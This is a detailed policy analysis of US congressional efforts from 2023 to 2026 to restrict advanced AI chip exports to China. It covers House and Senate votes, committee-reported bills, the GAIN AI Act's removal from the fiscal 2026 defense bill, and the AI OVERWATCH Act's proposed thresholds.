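The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369–22, but that margin is weaker evidence that the bill will become law than it seems, partly because the House voted under suspension of the rules. Leaders choose that procedure when they already expect a wide margin. Passage required two-thirds of the votes cast, or 261 of 391. The chair had already ruled on a voice vote that two-thirds of the members favored the bill when Lawler, its sponsor, asked for a recorded vote, which gave him a tally to show the Senate.

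The bill probably also drew votes from both parties because it leaves the main decision to the Secretary of Commerce, whereas a ban on particular chips would have forced them to agree on a policy. Huizenga praised it for giving "all administrations" the authority to restrict China's access to advanced AI. Amo told Democrats that passing it would send President Trump a message that he had to do more.

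All 22 opponents were Republicans, and none spoke in the debate. Twenty of them also voted against the next bill that evening, which extended duty-free treatment for imports from some African countries. Their votes may therefore reflect their general view of trade legislation more than their view of cloud computing.

The Senate's unanimous consent is better evidence of support for the whistleblower bill, S. 1473, because any senator present could have stopped it. The bill also has an easier final step. The House can pass it under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds vote but doesn't let a single member block the bill, and the 43–1 committee vote suggests that it would get two-thirds. The Remote Access Security Act has no comparable route in the Senate.

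The size of a vote does not predict whether a bill will become law. The House passed both the transparency act and the first Remote Access Security Act by voice vote, but the Senate passed only the transparency act, and the other bill expired.

### Other possible entries

Few other bills nearly qualify for this category. The House passed H.R. 5613 on the same day in 2024 that it first passed the Remote Access Security Act, according to the Congressional Record, but H.R. 5613 does not qualify because it concerns sanctions. Speaker Johnson's package that month contained other bills on China, and one of them might affect chip exports under a broad reading, so the count for the 118th Congress is a minimum. The GAIN AI Act also does not qualify, because the Senate passed it only as part of the defense bill.

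## Measures that cleared committee and went no further

Most of the chip export measures that have won a vote in Congress since 2023 cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee and got no further. One was the ENFORCE Act, which expired in January 2025. The committee approved sixteen more bills on 22 April 2026, which will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

### What a committee vote commits members to

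When a committee votes to report a bill, it recommends that the full chamber pass it. A member who votes yes in committee can still vote no on the floor, and some members vote yes to keep a bill moving while its sponsors negotiate changes. After the vote, the committee files a written report, and the bill goes on a calendar of bills that the House may take up. House leaders choose which of those bills get a vote.

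A bill can stall after clearing committee even if most members support it. Floor time is limited, the White House may object, or the sponsor may hope to attach the text to a larger bill. Leaders rarely explain why they have not scheduled a bill, so the public record usually shows only the committee vote.

The forecasting site 535.fyi's *H.R. 8284 — Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* estimates the size of this obstacle for one of the April bills. In June 2026, its model gave the bill a 15 percent chance of getting a House vote, a 96 percent chance of passing the House if it got one, and a 9 percent chance of enactment. These are one model's estimates, but the low chance of a vote fits what has happened to most of the committee's bills.

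### The ENFORCE Act

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act, H.R. 8315, on 8 May 2024. Its cosponsors included the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, and its next chairman, Brian Mast. The committee approved an amended version 43–3 on 22 May. CongressDocket's *ENFORCE Act* lists no action after that vote, and the bill expired with the 118th Congress.

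McCaul argued that BIS could already stop sales of advanced chips but lacked "clear legal authority" over exports of AI systems (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024). The ENFORCE Act would have amended ECRA to let BIS restrict transfers of AI systems that posed a national security risk and bar American AI companies from working with the Chinese Communist Party. McCaul said the bill would allow controls on closed systems, whose developers keep the model to themselves, without affecting open-source ones.

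The bill is a borderline case because its main new power concerned AI models. Its official title also covers "other enabling technologies", which is broad enough to include chips, but McCaul himself said BIS could already control chips. The bill counts here only for what it would have added on chips, which was probably little, so a strict count could leave it out.

BIS may also have needed the bill less than McCaul thought. In June 2026, *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (O'Kane, 2026) reported that the AI developer Anthropic had suspended access to two of its models after an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells a company that particular exports need a license. BIS therefore seems to believe that it has some power over AI models under existing law, though a company's compliance does not settle whether a court would agree.

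The ENFORCE Act had nearly as much committee support as a bill that went further. It cleared committee 43–3, while an earlier version of the transparency act left the same committee 43–0 and reached the House floor in 2024, according to the Congressional Record. The transparency bill required only information from BIS, while the ENFORCE Act would have allowed export controls on a new industry.

### The session of 22 April 2026

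The committee approved all 22 measures it called up that day. Two concern diplomacy, and the other 20 concern export controls in some form. They include the House version of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, which is one of the three chip bills proposed for the defense bill. Another covers synthetic biology, and one would punish foreign companies that copy American AI models by extracting their features.

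The remaining sixteen measures relate to chips. The votes in the table come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Many of the descriptions draw on *Action Alert* (2026) by FDD Action, an advocacy group that endorsed eleven of the sixteen.

| Bill | What it would do | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 5853 | Raise the civil penalty ceiling from $300,000 to $1.2 million per violation, or from two to four times the value of the transaction | 44–0 |
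| H.R. 6058 | Direct the State Department to seek matching chip controls from allies | 44–0 |
| H.R. 6331 | Study how Chinese companies obtain technology through US subsidiaries | 44–0 |
| H.R. 7962 | Change the review of how agencies settle export control disputes | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8169 | Require votes on Entity List proposals within 30 days | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8202 | Give the government ten years, up from five, to bring cases | 44–0 |
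| H.R. 8285 | Require a competitive market review of some license applications | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8289 | Set a target for license decisions and require reports on delays | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8287 | Require a report on how well chip controls on China work | 43–0 |
| H.R. 8284 | Open up BIS licensing policy and reform its advisory committees | 43–1 |
| H.R. 7003 | Let BIS hire technical experts outside normal civil service rules | 42–2 |
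| H.R. 4505 | Station more export control officers abroad | 41–3 |
| H.R. 4920 | Modernize BIS's computer systems | 39–5 |
| H.R. 8288 | Help companies comply with ECRA | 39–5 |
| H.R. 6996 | Promote exports of American AI chips and software to trusted partners | 37–7 |
| H.R. 8036 | Let the State, Defense and Energy departments propose export rules | 25–19 |

Only three of the sixteen measures (H.R. 6058, 6996 and 8287) mention semiconductors or computing hardware in their official titles. Most of the others would change how BIS handles every controlled item, including chips. None would ban the sale of a particular chip.

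Bills that would create a new restriction or change who decides drew the most opposition. H.R. 8036, which would let other departments force an interagency vote on rules they propose, drew 19 votes against. The synthetic biology bill, which would require new licenses, drew 14, and the MATCH Act drew eight. H.R. 8169 would also tighten licensing for some companies, but it passed unanimously.

### What a presumption of denial does

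BIS's policy for reviewing a license application depends on the item and the buyer. Suppose an exporter asks to sell 1,000 restricted chips to a Chinese cloud company. Under case-by-case review, which BIS has applied to H200-class chips since January 2026, officials weigh the risks of the sale without presuming approval or denial. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the exporter gives them a strong enough reason to make an exception. An ordinary commercial reason would usually fail.

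The Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act (H.R. 8284), which McCaul introduced on 15 April 2026, addresses the lack of public criteria for such exceptions. It would give the Commerce Department 90 days after enactment to publish the standards and factors that licensing officers should consider (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees would receive them at least a week before publication.

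The text of H.R. 8169, from the U.S. Congress, would apply a presumption of denial to any license application involving a company that officials have added to the Entity List through the bill's new fast-track procedure. The bill would not place any chip or country under that presumption. A summary in *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026), from Rep. Michael McCaul's office, is therefore misleading where it says the bill would "enforce" a presumption of denial for sensitive technology.

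Members of Congress could use published criteria to challenge an approval that did not meet them, and exporters could use the criteria to write stronger applications.

H.R. 8284 has three other main parts:

- **Is-informed letters.** BIS would have to send licenses under these letters through the usual interagency review, and a letter would lapse unless BIS published its terms. McCaul complained that a letter can restrict one company while its competitor carries on selling.
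- **Advisory committees.** Commerce would have to appoint technical committees on eight subjects, including one on computing that covers semiconductors and AI. McCaul told colleagues that industry representatives had long filled these committees on their own.
- **The foundry rule.** Commerce would have 120 days to report on how the January 2025 rule for contract chipmakers is working.

The bill's 60-day period for letters starts when BIS issues a license under a letter, not when it sends the letter. If BIS sent a letter and then approved no licenses under it, the letter could apparently stay in force and unpublished, so the provision would not cover the letters that restrict a company most.

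The text also became milder after its introduction. The April version divided committee seats equally among national security experts, industry specialists and academics, and required that Congress receive the minutes of each meeting. McCaul's June version kept the three groups but dropped the equal shares, the minutes requirement and a statement that US policy is to keep American technology from aiding foreign adversaries' military modernization. Some of these changes may date from the amendment the committee adopted in April.

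### A bill to speed up licensing

Meeks and Darrell Issa, a California Republican, wrote the BIS Licensing Efficiency Act (H.R. 8289) in response to licensing delays at the bureau. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, Meeks argues that the backlog harms American companies that need licenses to fulfill their contracts.

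The press release also says that the bill directs BIS to decide within 90 days, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026) says only that the secretary "should" decide by then. If BIS had not reached a decision by 120 days, it would have to tell the applicant why. An executive order and BIS's own regulations already call for officials to resolve an application within 90 days or refer it to the president, and ECRA contains a nonbinding goal of 30 days.

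The reporting rules would require BIS to give Congress the average and median processing times every quarter, along with the number of applications that had waited at least 90 days. The bureau's published average for 2025, 62 days, can hide long delays. If nine applications took 30 days each and one took 350, the average would be 62 days but the median would be 30.

BIS would also have to break down processing times by export control code, so Congress could see how long licenses for advanced AI chips take. The bill does not require the same breakdown for approvals and refusals. It would direct the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the licensing process. The bill does not favor refusal over approval, and faster reviews could speed up chip sales to China as well as to allies.

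### What happened after April

Sponsors of at least three of the sixteen bills tried to attach them to the defense bill. McCaul submitted H.R. 8284 to the House Rules Committee in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Meeks submitted the text of H.R. 8289, and Ryan Mackenzie, a Pennsylvania Republican, submitted the ten-year limit from H.R. 8202. The committee decides which amendments the House may consider, and it allowed hundreds.

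The 320 amendments listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* include none of the three measures or any other BIS licensing or enforcement bill from the April session. They do include a McCaul amendment on testing drones. The House passed the defense bill 216–212 in July, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. Because the three measures never entered that bill through a floor amendment, they count as reported from committee, not as added to the defense bill and later removed.

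In June, Senators Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a companion to H.R. 8284. Committees must take up a companion separately, and its introduction did not change the House bill's record. In late August, Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, still listed the April vote as the House bill's latest action. House leaders do not appear to have brought any of the sixteen measures to the floor by early December.

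### Sixteen advances or one agenda

Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) described a growing appetite in Congress for restricting China's access to AI technology, but expected objections from the White House and industry. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*, John Moolenaar called the committee votes a "critical step." TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Alert* (2026) judged that the bills' path remained uncertain.

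The committee approved nine of the sixteen bills without a vote against, and many had sponsors from both parties. It also produced finished text that negotiators could add to a later bill.

The number of bills approved that day, sixteen, is a poor measure of how far Congress moved. A chairman generally calls up bills that he expects to pass, so a perfect record on one day mostly reflects his choice of bills. Members introduced at least five of the sixteen on the same day, one week before the session. The official titles of ten refer to ECRA, and the committee could have combined those ten into one bill, which would have reduced the count to seven without changing what the committee approved.

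The bills also have different aims. Higher penalties and more officers abroad would make the controls harder to evade, while H.R. 6996 would promote exports and H.R. 8288 would make it easier for companies to follow the rules. The session is stronger evidence that one committee wanted to fix BIS than that Congress had agreed to reduce chip sales to China.

### The Senate Banking Committee

The Senate committee responsible for export controls, by contrast, does not appear to have reported any chip export bills in the current Congress. The Senate bypassed it to pass the transparency act and the whistleblower bill.

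In August two senators also introduced a bipartisan package of four bills on export controls, China's AI capabilities and foreign espionage (IANS, *US senators target China tech loopholes*, 2026). In September, as President Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Senators Schumer, Warren and Kim held a news conference to press him on export controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). On 3 December the Banking Committee subpoenaed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who agreed to testify in public on 17 December (Carter, *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick*, 2026). The hearing can produce new information about chip licenses, but the pending bills expire less than three weeks later.

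The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, can also affect legislation without holding a vote. His December endorsement of the three chip bills was his first, according to Political Wire. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to join the defense package. His endorsement therefore brought those three bills closer to enactment than the April votes brought the other sixteen.

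## Measures inserted in a larger bill and then removed

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act, a chip export measure, in the fiscal 2026 defense bill it passed in October 2025, but the version the president signed in December left it out. Negotiators had also dropped rules on American investment in Chinese technology from larger bills in 2023 and 2024, but those rules became law in the same defense act.

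### How a provision disappears

The House and Senate can formally settle differences between their defense bills through a conference committee, a temporary panel of members from both chambers. Baker McKenzie's *US Senate Passes Defense Policy Bill* predicted one for fiscal 2026, but the chambers never set one up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026), the leaders of the two Armed Services committees instead negotiated a single text, as they had for fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2025. They released it on 8 December as an amendment to an unrelated bill, S. 1071. The House approved it 312–112 two days later, and the Senate accepted it without changes on 17 December.

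S. 2296, which the Senate passed in October, still contains the GAIN AI Act. Negotiators wrote a new text without the act, and only that text went to the president. The procedure did not require a vote on the omission.

Members who disagreed had few options. House leaders brought up the agreement under a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate and usually bars amendments to a negotiated text. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune offered motions to amend the agreement and to send it back to committee, which leaders often do to keep other senators from offering amendments. He later withdrew the first motion, and the other lapsed when the Senate voted to limit debate, according to Open States. Senators then had to accept or reject the whole agreement. The enacted bill was 1,259 pages long, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus,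 2026).

The Senate passed both its October bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, and the December agreement, which did not, by votes of 77–20. Neither vote therefore measures support for the act.

The two committees also published an explanatory statement with the agreement. Such statements usually record that negotiators did not adopt a provision, but not who objected to it. Most public accounts of why a provision was removed therefore come from lobbyists, unnamed sources and the members who supported it.

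### What the GAIN AI Act required

GAIN stands for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, submitted the text as an amendment on 2 September 2025, and the Congressional Record (2025) printed it in full. It would have required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere outside a list of mostly friendly countries. For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, the seller would also have had to take these steps:

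1. Publish a notice of the planned sale, including the price and quantity, where American buyers could see it.
2. Give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms.
3. Serve those buyers first.
4. Certify that it had no backlog of American requests for the same or a comparable chip, that it could not foresee the sale causing one or cutting production for American customers, and that it was not offering foreign buyers better terms.

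The same steps would have applied to sales in any country that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. BIS would have had to refuse any application that lacked the certification.

If a company planned to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese cloud provider and American startups asked for 3,000 of them, the startups would get the 3,000 and the company could apply for a license to export the other 7,000. But if another American customer was still waiting for a comparable chip, the company could not sign the certification and could export none. The backlog condition was therefore much stricter than the right of first refusal, which got most of the attention. A company that met every condition would still have needed BIS to approve the license.

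The act would have covered chips that Nvidia designed to stay within existing limits, such as the H20. It would have applied to any chip on BIS's advanced list with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, whatever its computing speed. The H20's bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second.

The act did not ban any sales. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) overstated the September text by listing a ban on selling to competing countries among its requirements. That text did include a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, that the government should refuse licenses for chips with a total processing power of 4,800 or more. The H200 has more than three times that.

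### How the act entered the Senate bill

The act entered the defense bill without a separate vote. In September, Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, included it in his manager's amendment, which Washington Technology described as a package of noncontroversial amendments. On 9 October, after voting on amendments to the package, the Senate adopted it by unanimous consent and passed the bill (U.S. Senate, *Senate Floor Activity*, 2025).

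The Senate had agreed that certain amendments considered that day would need 60 votes. One from Florida Republican Rick Scott, on the inspector general of the Federal Reserve Board, failed despite a 53–43 majority. The GAIN AI Act did not need 60 votes because it was already in the base text. This made it easier to pass, but its sponsors entered the final negotiations without a recorded vote on it that they could cite.

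The defense bill that the House passed on 10 September also had no counterpart to them, although John Moolenaar had filed a similar amendment with the House Rules Committee (2025).

### The arguments for and against

Banks presented the act as a way to put domestic customers first, calling it "simply an American first amendment to the NDAA defense bill" on Steve Bannon's podcast. Warren said it would mean that American customers "aren't forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants", according to Washington Technology.

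Some supporters were at least as concerned about China's capabilities as about American waiting times. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the act, welcomed the Senate vote in a post, MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. The post also warns about the B30A, a new Nvidia chip for China that it describes as more powerful than the H20 and the H100. A rule giving American buyers priority would slow such sales only while those buyers wanted the same production capacity.

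Microsoft and Amazon, both large chip buyers, backed the act, which would have given them priority for AI chips over their Chinese rivals, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

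In its reply in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*, Nvidia accused "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply" of trying to overturn President Trump's AI policy. It also said that it would not deprive American customers and that the act would restrict global competition. These two arguments are in tension. If no American customer was waiting, Nvidia could usually have signed the certification, and the main burdens would have been a three-week delay and the publication of its prices. The act would have seriously limited exports only if there was a shortage.

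The evidence on a shortage was mixed. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that "everything is sold out". Nvidia later said he was referring to cloud rentals, not chip sales. But a cloud company that rents out all its chips has a reason to buy more, so the correction does not show that supply was ample.

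Critics outside the industry worried more about the long term. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the think tank CSIS, points to the risk of "designing out", in which foreign companies respond to controls by developing products that contain no American technology and so fall outside the controls. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that the act would shrink the world market for American chips.

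The White House also opposed the act. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Senate Republicans in September to drop it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Sacks argued that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips and that the United States could lose the AI race to Huawei unless it sold its chips more widely.

### The November rewrite and the removal

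On 6 November, while the defense bill was still in negotiation, Banks and Warren introduced a revised version as a separate bill, S. 3150. Four more senators joined them, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and the six sponsors were evenly split between the parties. The text of the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) seems designed to answer the objections to the September version:

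- It covers only chips designed or marketed for data centers.
- A backlog means documented orders that the seller cannot fill within normal delivery times.
- Sellers do not have to disclose prices, customers or contract terms.
- Sellers have to look only 12 months ahead when they certify that a sale will not cause a backlog.

The bill also gained a benefit for cloud companies. An American company that BIS designated as trusted could send chips to its own data centers in most countries without the usual license if it kept most of its computing power in the United States and met ownership and security rules. Microsoft and Amazon would have been obvious candidates. But the bill became stricter by covering sales to companies with headquarters or a parent company in a country of concern, even if the chips went elsewhere.

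The defense bill omitted the act despite the rewrite. Huang visited Washington on 3 December and spoke to reporters outside the office of House Speaker Mike Johnson. Within days, Transport Topics carried a Bloomberg report that the White House had lobbied against the act and that the defense bill would not contain it. On 8 December, the day the negotiators released their text, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

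The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the White House and Nvidia influenced the outcome. House leaders had not put the act in their own bill and might have refused it anyway. Sacks had failed to get it removed from the Senate bill in September, and the opposition succeeded only after the decision passed from the full Senate to a small group of negotiators.

BIS kept part of the idea when it opened H200-class chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, requiring exporters to certify that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips. This condition does not give American buyers a right of first refusal, and a future administration can withdraw it without Congress.

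Banks was still promoting S. 3150 in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, lists no progress for the bill beyond referral to the Senate Banking Committee.

### The investment rules that failed twice

The Senate voted 91–6 in July 2023 to add investment rules to its defense bill for fiscal 2024. The amendment, from John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, would have required Americans to notify the Treasury Department of certain investments in Chinese technology companies, including those working on semiconductors and AI, but would not have prohibited any investments.

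The House and Senate did form a conference committee that year, but its final text left the rules out. Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who then chaired the House Financial Services Committee, had opposed them, and his objection prevailed despite the Senate's margin. He preferred sanctions on particular Chinese companies to rules for whole industries.

The rules returned in December 2024 in a spending bill that leaders of both parties had negotiated to keep the government open. This version would have prohibited some investments and required notice of others. Elon Musk and President-elect Trump attacked the bill as a whole, and House Republican leaders abandoned it within days. Congress then passed a much shorter bill that left out the investment rules along with many other provisions.

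Cornyn tried again in 2025 with the FIGHT China Act, which the Senate added to its defense bill by voice vote on 9 October. Like the GAIN AI Act, it was absent from the House bill. In early December a source told Nextgov/FCW that GAIN might be dead but that the FIGHT China Act's investment rules might still be saved. A revised version of the FIGHT China Act stayed in the final defense bill and became law.

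| | Investment rules, 2023 | Investment rules, 2024 | Investment rules, 2025 | GAIN AI Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger bill | Defense bill for fiscal 2024 | Year-end spending deal | Defense bill for fiscal 2026 | Defense bill for fiscal 2026 |
| Senate vote on the provision | 91–6 | None | Voice vote | None |
| In the House's own bill | No | Leaders negotiated one text | No | No |
| Main known opposition | House committee chairman | Musk and Trump, to the whole deal | None on the same scale | White House and Nvidia |
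| Result | Removed | Removed | Enacted | Removed |

### What changed in 2025

President Biden ordered the Treasury investment program a few weeks after the 91–6 vote in 2023, so by 2025 Congress only had to decide whether to write the program into law and extend it.

The Senate's 2025 version kept the rules for whole industries and, according to Baker McKenzie, added authority to sanction participants in China's defense and surveillance industries. It therefore combined McHenry's preferred approach with the one the Senate had backed in 2023.

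The people in charge were different too. McHenry had left Congress, and Tim Scott, by then chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had cosponsored the FIGHT China Act. The Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025) lists the act among the committee's successes in the final bill. Scott was not a sponsor of the GAIN AI Act. President Trump's position also helped, since he had said in a February 2025 memorandum that his administration would consider wider limits on American investment in China.

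The GAIN AI Act and the investment rules were in the same bill and went through the same negotiations, but only the investment rules survived. Both had bipartisan support, and neither was in the House bill, so the lack of a House counterpart cannot explain the different outcomes. The remaining differences are White House opposition to the GAIN AI Act, Scott's sponsorship of the investment rules and the existing Treasury program. All three favored the investment rules, so the comparison does not show which mattered most.

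Other provisions from the same year suggest that one powerful supporter was not enough to get a measure into the final bill. The ROAD to Housing Act, a housing package, was one of Scott's priorities. His committee approved it 24–0, and the Senate included it in the bill it passed, according to Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Secures Key Victories in Senate-Passed NDAA* (2025). The final text omitted it. Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* reports that French Hill, McHenry's successor at House Financial Services, opposed including it. Trump's support did not get a ban on state AI laws into the bill either, according to MeriTalk.

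These cases fit the explanation that a provision from one chamber survives if nobody with influence over the negotiations objects strongly enough. That explanation is easy to overapply, though, because reporters look for an opponent after a provision fails but have less reason to look for one after it succeeds.

### Does removal show weak support?

A measure's removal could mean that its support was shallow. The GAIN AI Act fits this reading in some ways, since no senator had to vote on it separately and its supporters did not stop the defense bill after the act was removed. Warren, Schumer and Banks could have valued the act, but not enough to block pay and equipment for the armed forces.

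The investment rules won 91 votes in the Senate in 2023, but the negotiators still dropped them. A provision with broad support can fail if its supporters care about it less than one well-placed opponent does. Removal is therefore better evidence of how strong the opposition was at the end of the process than of how many members were in favor.

Removal from a larger bill could also be a common step on the way to enactment. Between attempts, sponsors of the investment rules revised the text, and the executive branch built a program that made the final version easier to accept. A failed insertion can give sponsors finished language and show them whose objections they need to answer. Sponsors of the GAIN AI Act made that kind of adjustment in their November rewrite.

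The investment rules show that a measure can become law after being removed from a larger bill, but not that this is common. They are well known partly because they eventually passed, while provisions that sponsors gave up on get little attention. Estimating how often removed measures become law would require listing everything negotiators dropped from several years of defense bills and checking which provisions were later enacted. One success and one unresolved case are too few to tell whether the rate is closer to one in ten or nine in ten.

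The 14 months since the Senate approved the GAIN AI Act are only weak evidence that it won't become law. The investment rules took 29 months to go from the 2023 Senate vote to the president's signature. Fourteen months after that vote, they had failed once and were about to fail again.

Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, may not need Congress to revive it. According to Faisal, he now champions the AI Overwatch Act, the centerpiece of the chip package proposed for the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban some sales outright instead of deciding which customers come first, as the GAIN AI Act would have done. If it becomes law, Banks will have won a stricter limit on the most powerful chips, but the GAIN AI Act will still count as inserted and removed.

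## The three chip bills proposed for the fiscal 2027 defense bill

As of 7 December 2026, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act are not law. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to add all three to the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The leaders do not appear to have released a final text, and neither chamber has voted on one. Senator Jim Banks told a defense forum in California on 5 December that adding the chip controls was "what we're about to do in the Senate NDAA", according to IANS.

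Each bill deals with a different way for China to obtain computing power.

| | AI OVERWATCH Act | Chip Security Act | MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill numbers | H.R. 6875, S. 4456 | H.R. 3447 | H.R. 8170 |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee | Approved 42–2, January 2026 | Approved, March 2026 | Approved with eight votes against, April 2026 |
| Route it would close | Buying advanced chips | Smuggling chips | Buying the machines that make chips |
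| Who would have to act | BIS, by refusing licenses | Commerce, then exporters | Allied governments, BIS and toolmakers |
| Main reported change since introduction | Ban cut from two years to 18 months | More time for Commerce to act | Servicing ban replaced by a permission requirement |

No other committee, and neither full chamber, appears to have voted on any of the three by itself, so each still counts as reported.

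### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Three months after the House committee approved Brian Mast's version, Banks introduced the Senate version on 30 April 2026 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would add a section to ECRA.

The bill sorts data center chips into two groups, using measures from BIS's rules. Total processing performance (TPP) is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. An 800-square-millimeter chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000 and a performance density of 20.

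- "Covered" chips need an individual license, and BIS must notify Congress before granting one. A chip is covered if its TPP is at least 4,800, with lower limits for denser chips. It is also covered if its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, which brings in the H20.
- "Restricted" chips cannot go to the listed countries at all. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21.
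- A chip that companies first marketed after 1 January 2026 is restricted at much lower levels, starting from the same TPP of 4,800 that makes an older chip merely covered.

BIS could therefore license the chip in the example if it was on sale before 2026 but would have to refuse an identical chip launched later. Lawfare gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips in the lower group. The launch-date rule would make it harder for Nvidia to design another slower chip for China like the H20, because a new chip would face a TPP limit less than a quarter of the limit for older chips.

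The bill calls China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia "countries of concern", and the Secretary of State could add others from the list of arms-embargoed countries. A buyer falls under the rules if it is located in one of these countries, or if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there, so a sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company would count as a sale to China.

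#### What would happen on signature

Under the April text, every existing license to sell covered chips to these buyers would end when the president signed the bill. BIS would have to refuse every new application within one business day. The refusals would continue until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China in AI. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so a slow department could prolong the halt on H200 sales.

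Under this part of the bill, any of the chips that BIS licensed for Chinese buyers this year would need a new license if they had not shipped. The immediate loss to Nvidia might be small, since Faisal reports that the company has stopped selling licensed H200s. The negotiators may have changed the clause.

#### The 30 days for Congress

After the halt ended, BIS could license covered chips again, but only by going through Congress first. At least 30 days before approving a sale, it would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application, the proposed license and its supporting analysis. BIS would also have to certify that:

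- the buyer has not supported the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, and will not do so
- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips or components for American buyers
- the sale will not erode the US lead in installed computing power
- the sale will not harm national security

The notice period would double to 60 days for applications that reach Congress between 10 July and 7 September, when members are usually away for the summer.

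The April text gives Congress no new way to stop the sale. Mast included one in an amendment he filed with the House Rules Committee in June. Under the amendment, BIS could not issue the license if Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale within 30 days of receiving the certification. Faisal describes a similar 30-day window in the December package.

Congress would have difficulty using this power to block a sale. The president can veto a joint resolution, and probably would, because his own Commerce Department would have proposed the sale. Mast's text creates no fast procedure to force a vote, and its longer summer notice does not extend the 30 days for enacting a resolution. Congress has had a comparable power over foreign arms sales for decades and has never stopped a sale that way.

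The certifications may constrain BIS more than the threat of a vote. Officials would have to state in writing that a named Chinese company would not help China's military, and explain how the license conditions would ensure that. Members of Congress could then question them about those statements in a hearing.

*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a summary from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes somewhat different certifications in the July version. The department would certify that sales did not undermine American supply, divert the world's chipmaking capacity, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or give unauthorized parties remote access. The summary omits the broader certifications on national security and the US lead in computing power. If the negotiators dropped those certifications, BIS could approve sales more easily.

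#### How long the ban would last

Reports in January described the committee's ban on the most powerful chips as lasting at least two years. According to *Tech* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted, the version in the Senate manager's amendment cut this to 18 months.

The April Senate text and Mast's June text both freeze the chip thresholds until 24 months after Commerce delivers its strategy, but neither gives the ban an end date. After the freeze, BIS could change the thresholds if the change did not harm national security and a majority of the Operating Committee for Export Policy agreed. The State, Defense and Energy departments sit on that committee with Commerce. The two-year period in the news reports is probably this freeze.

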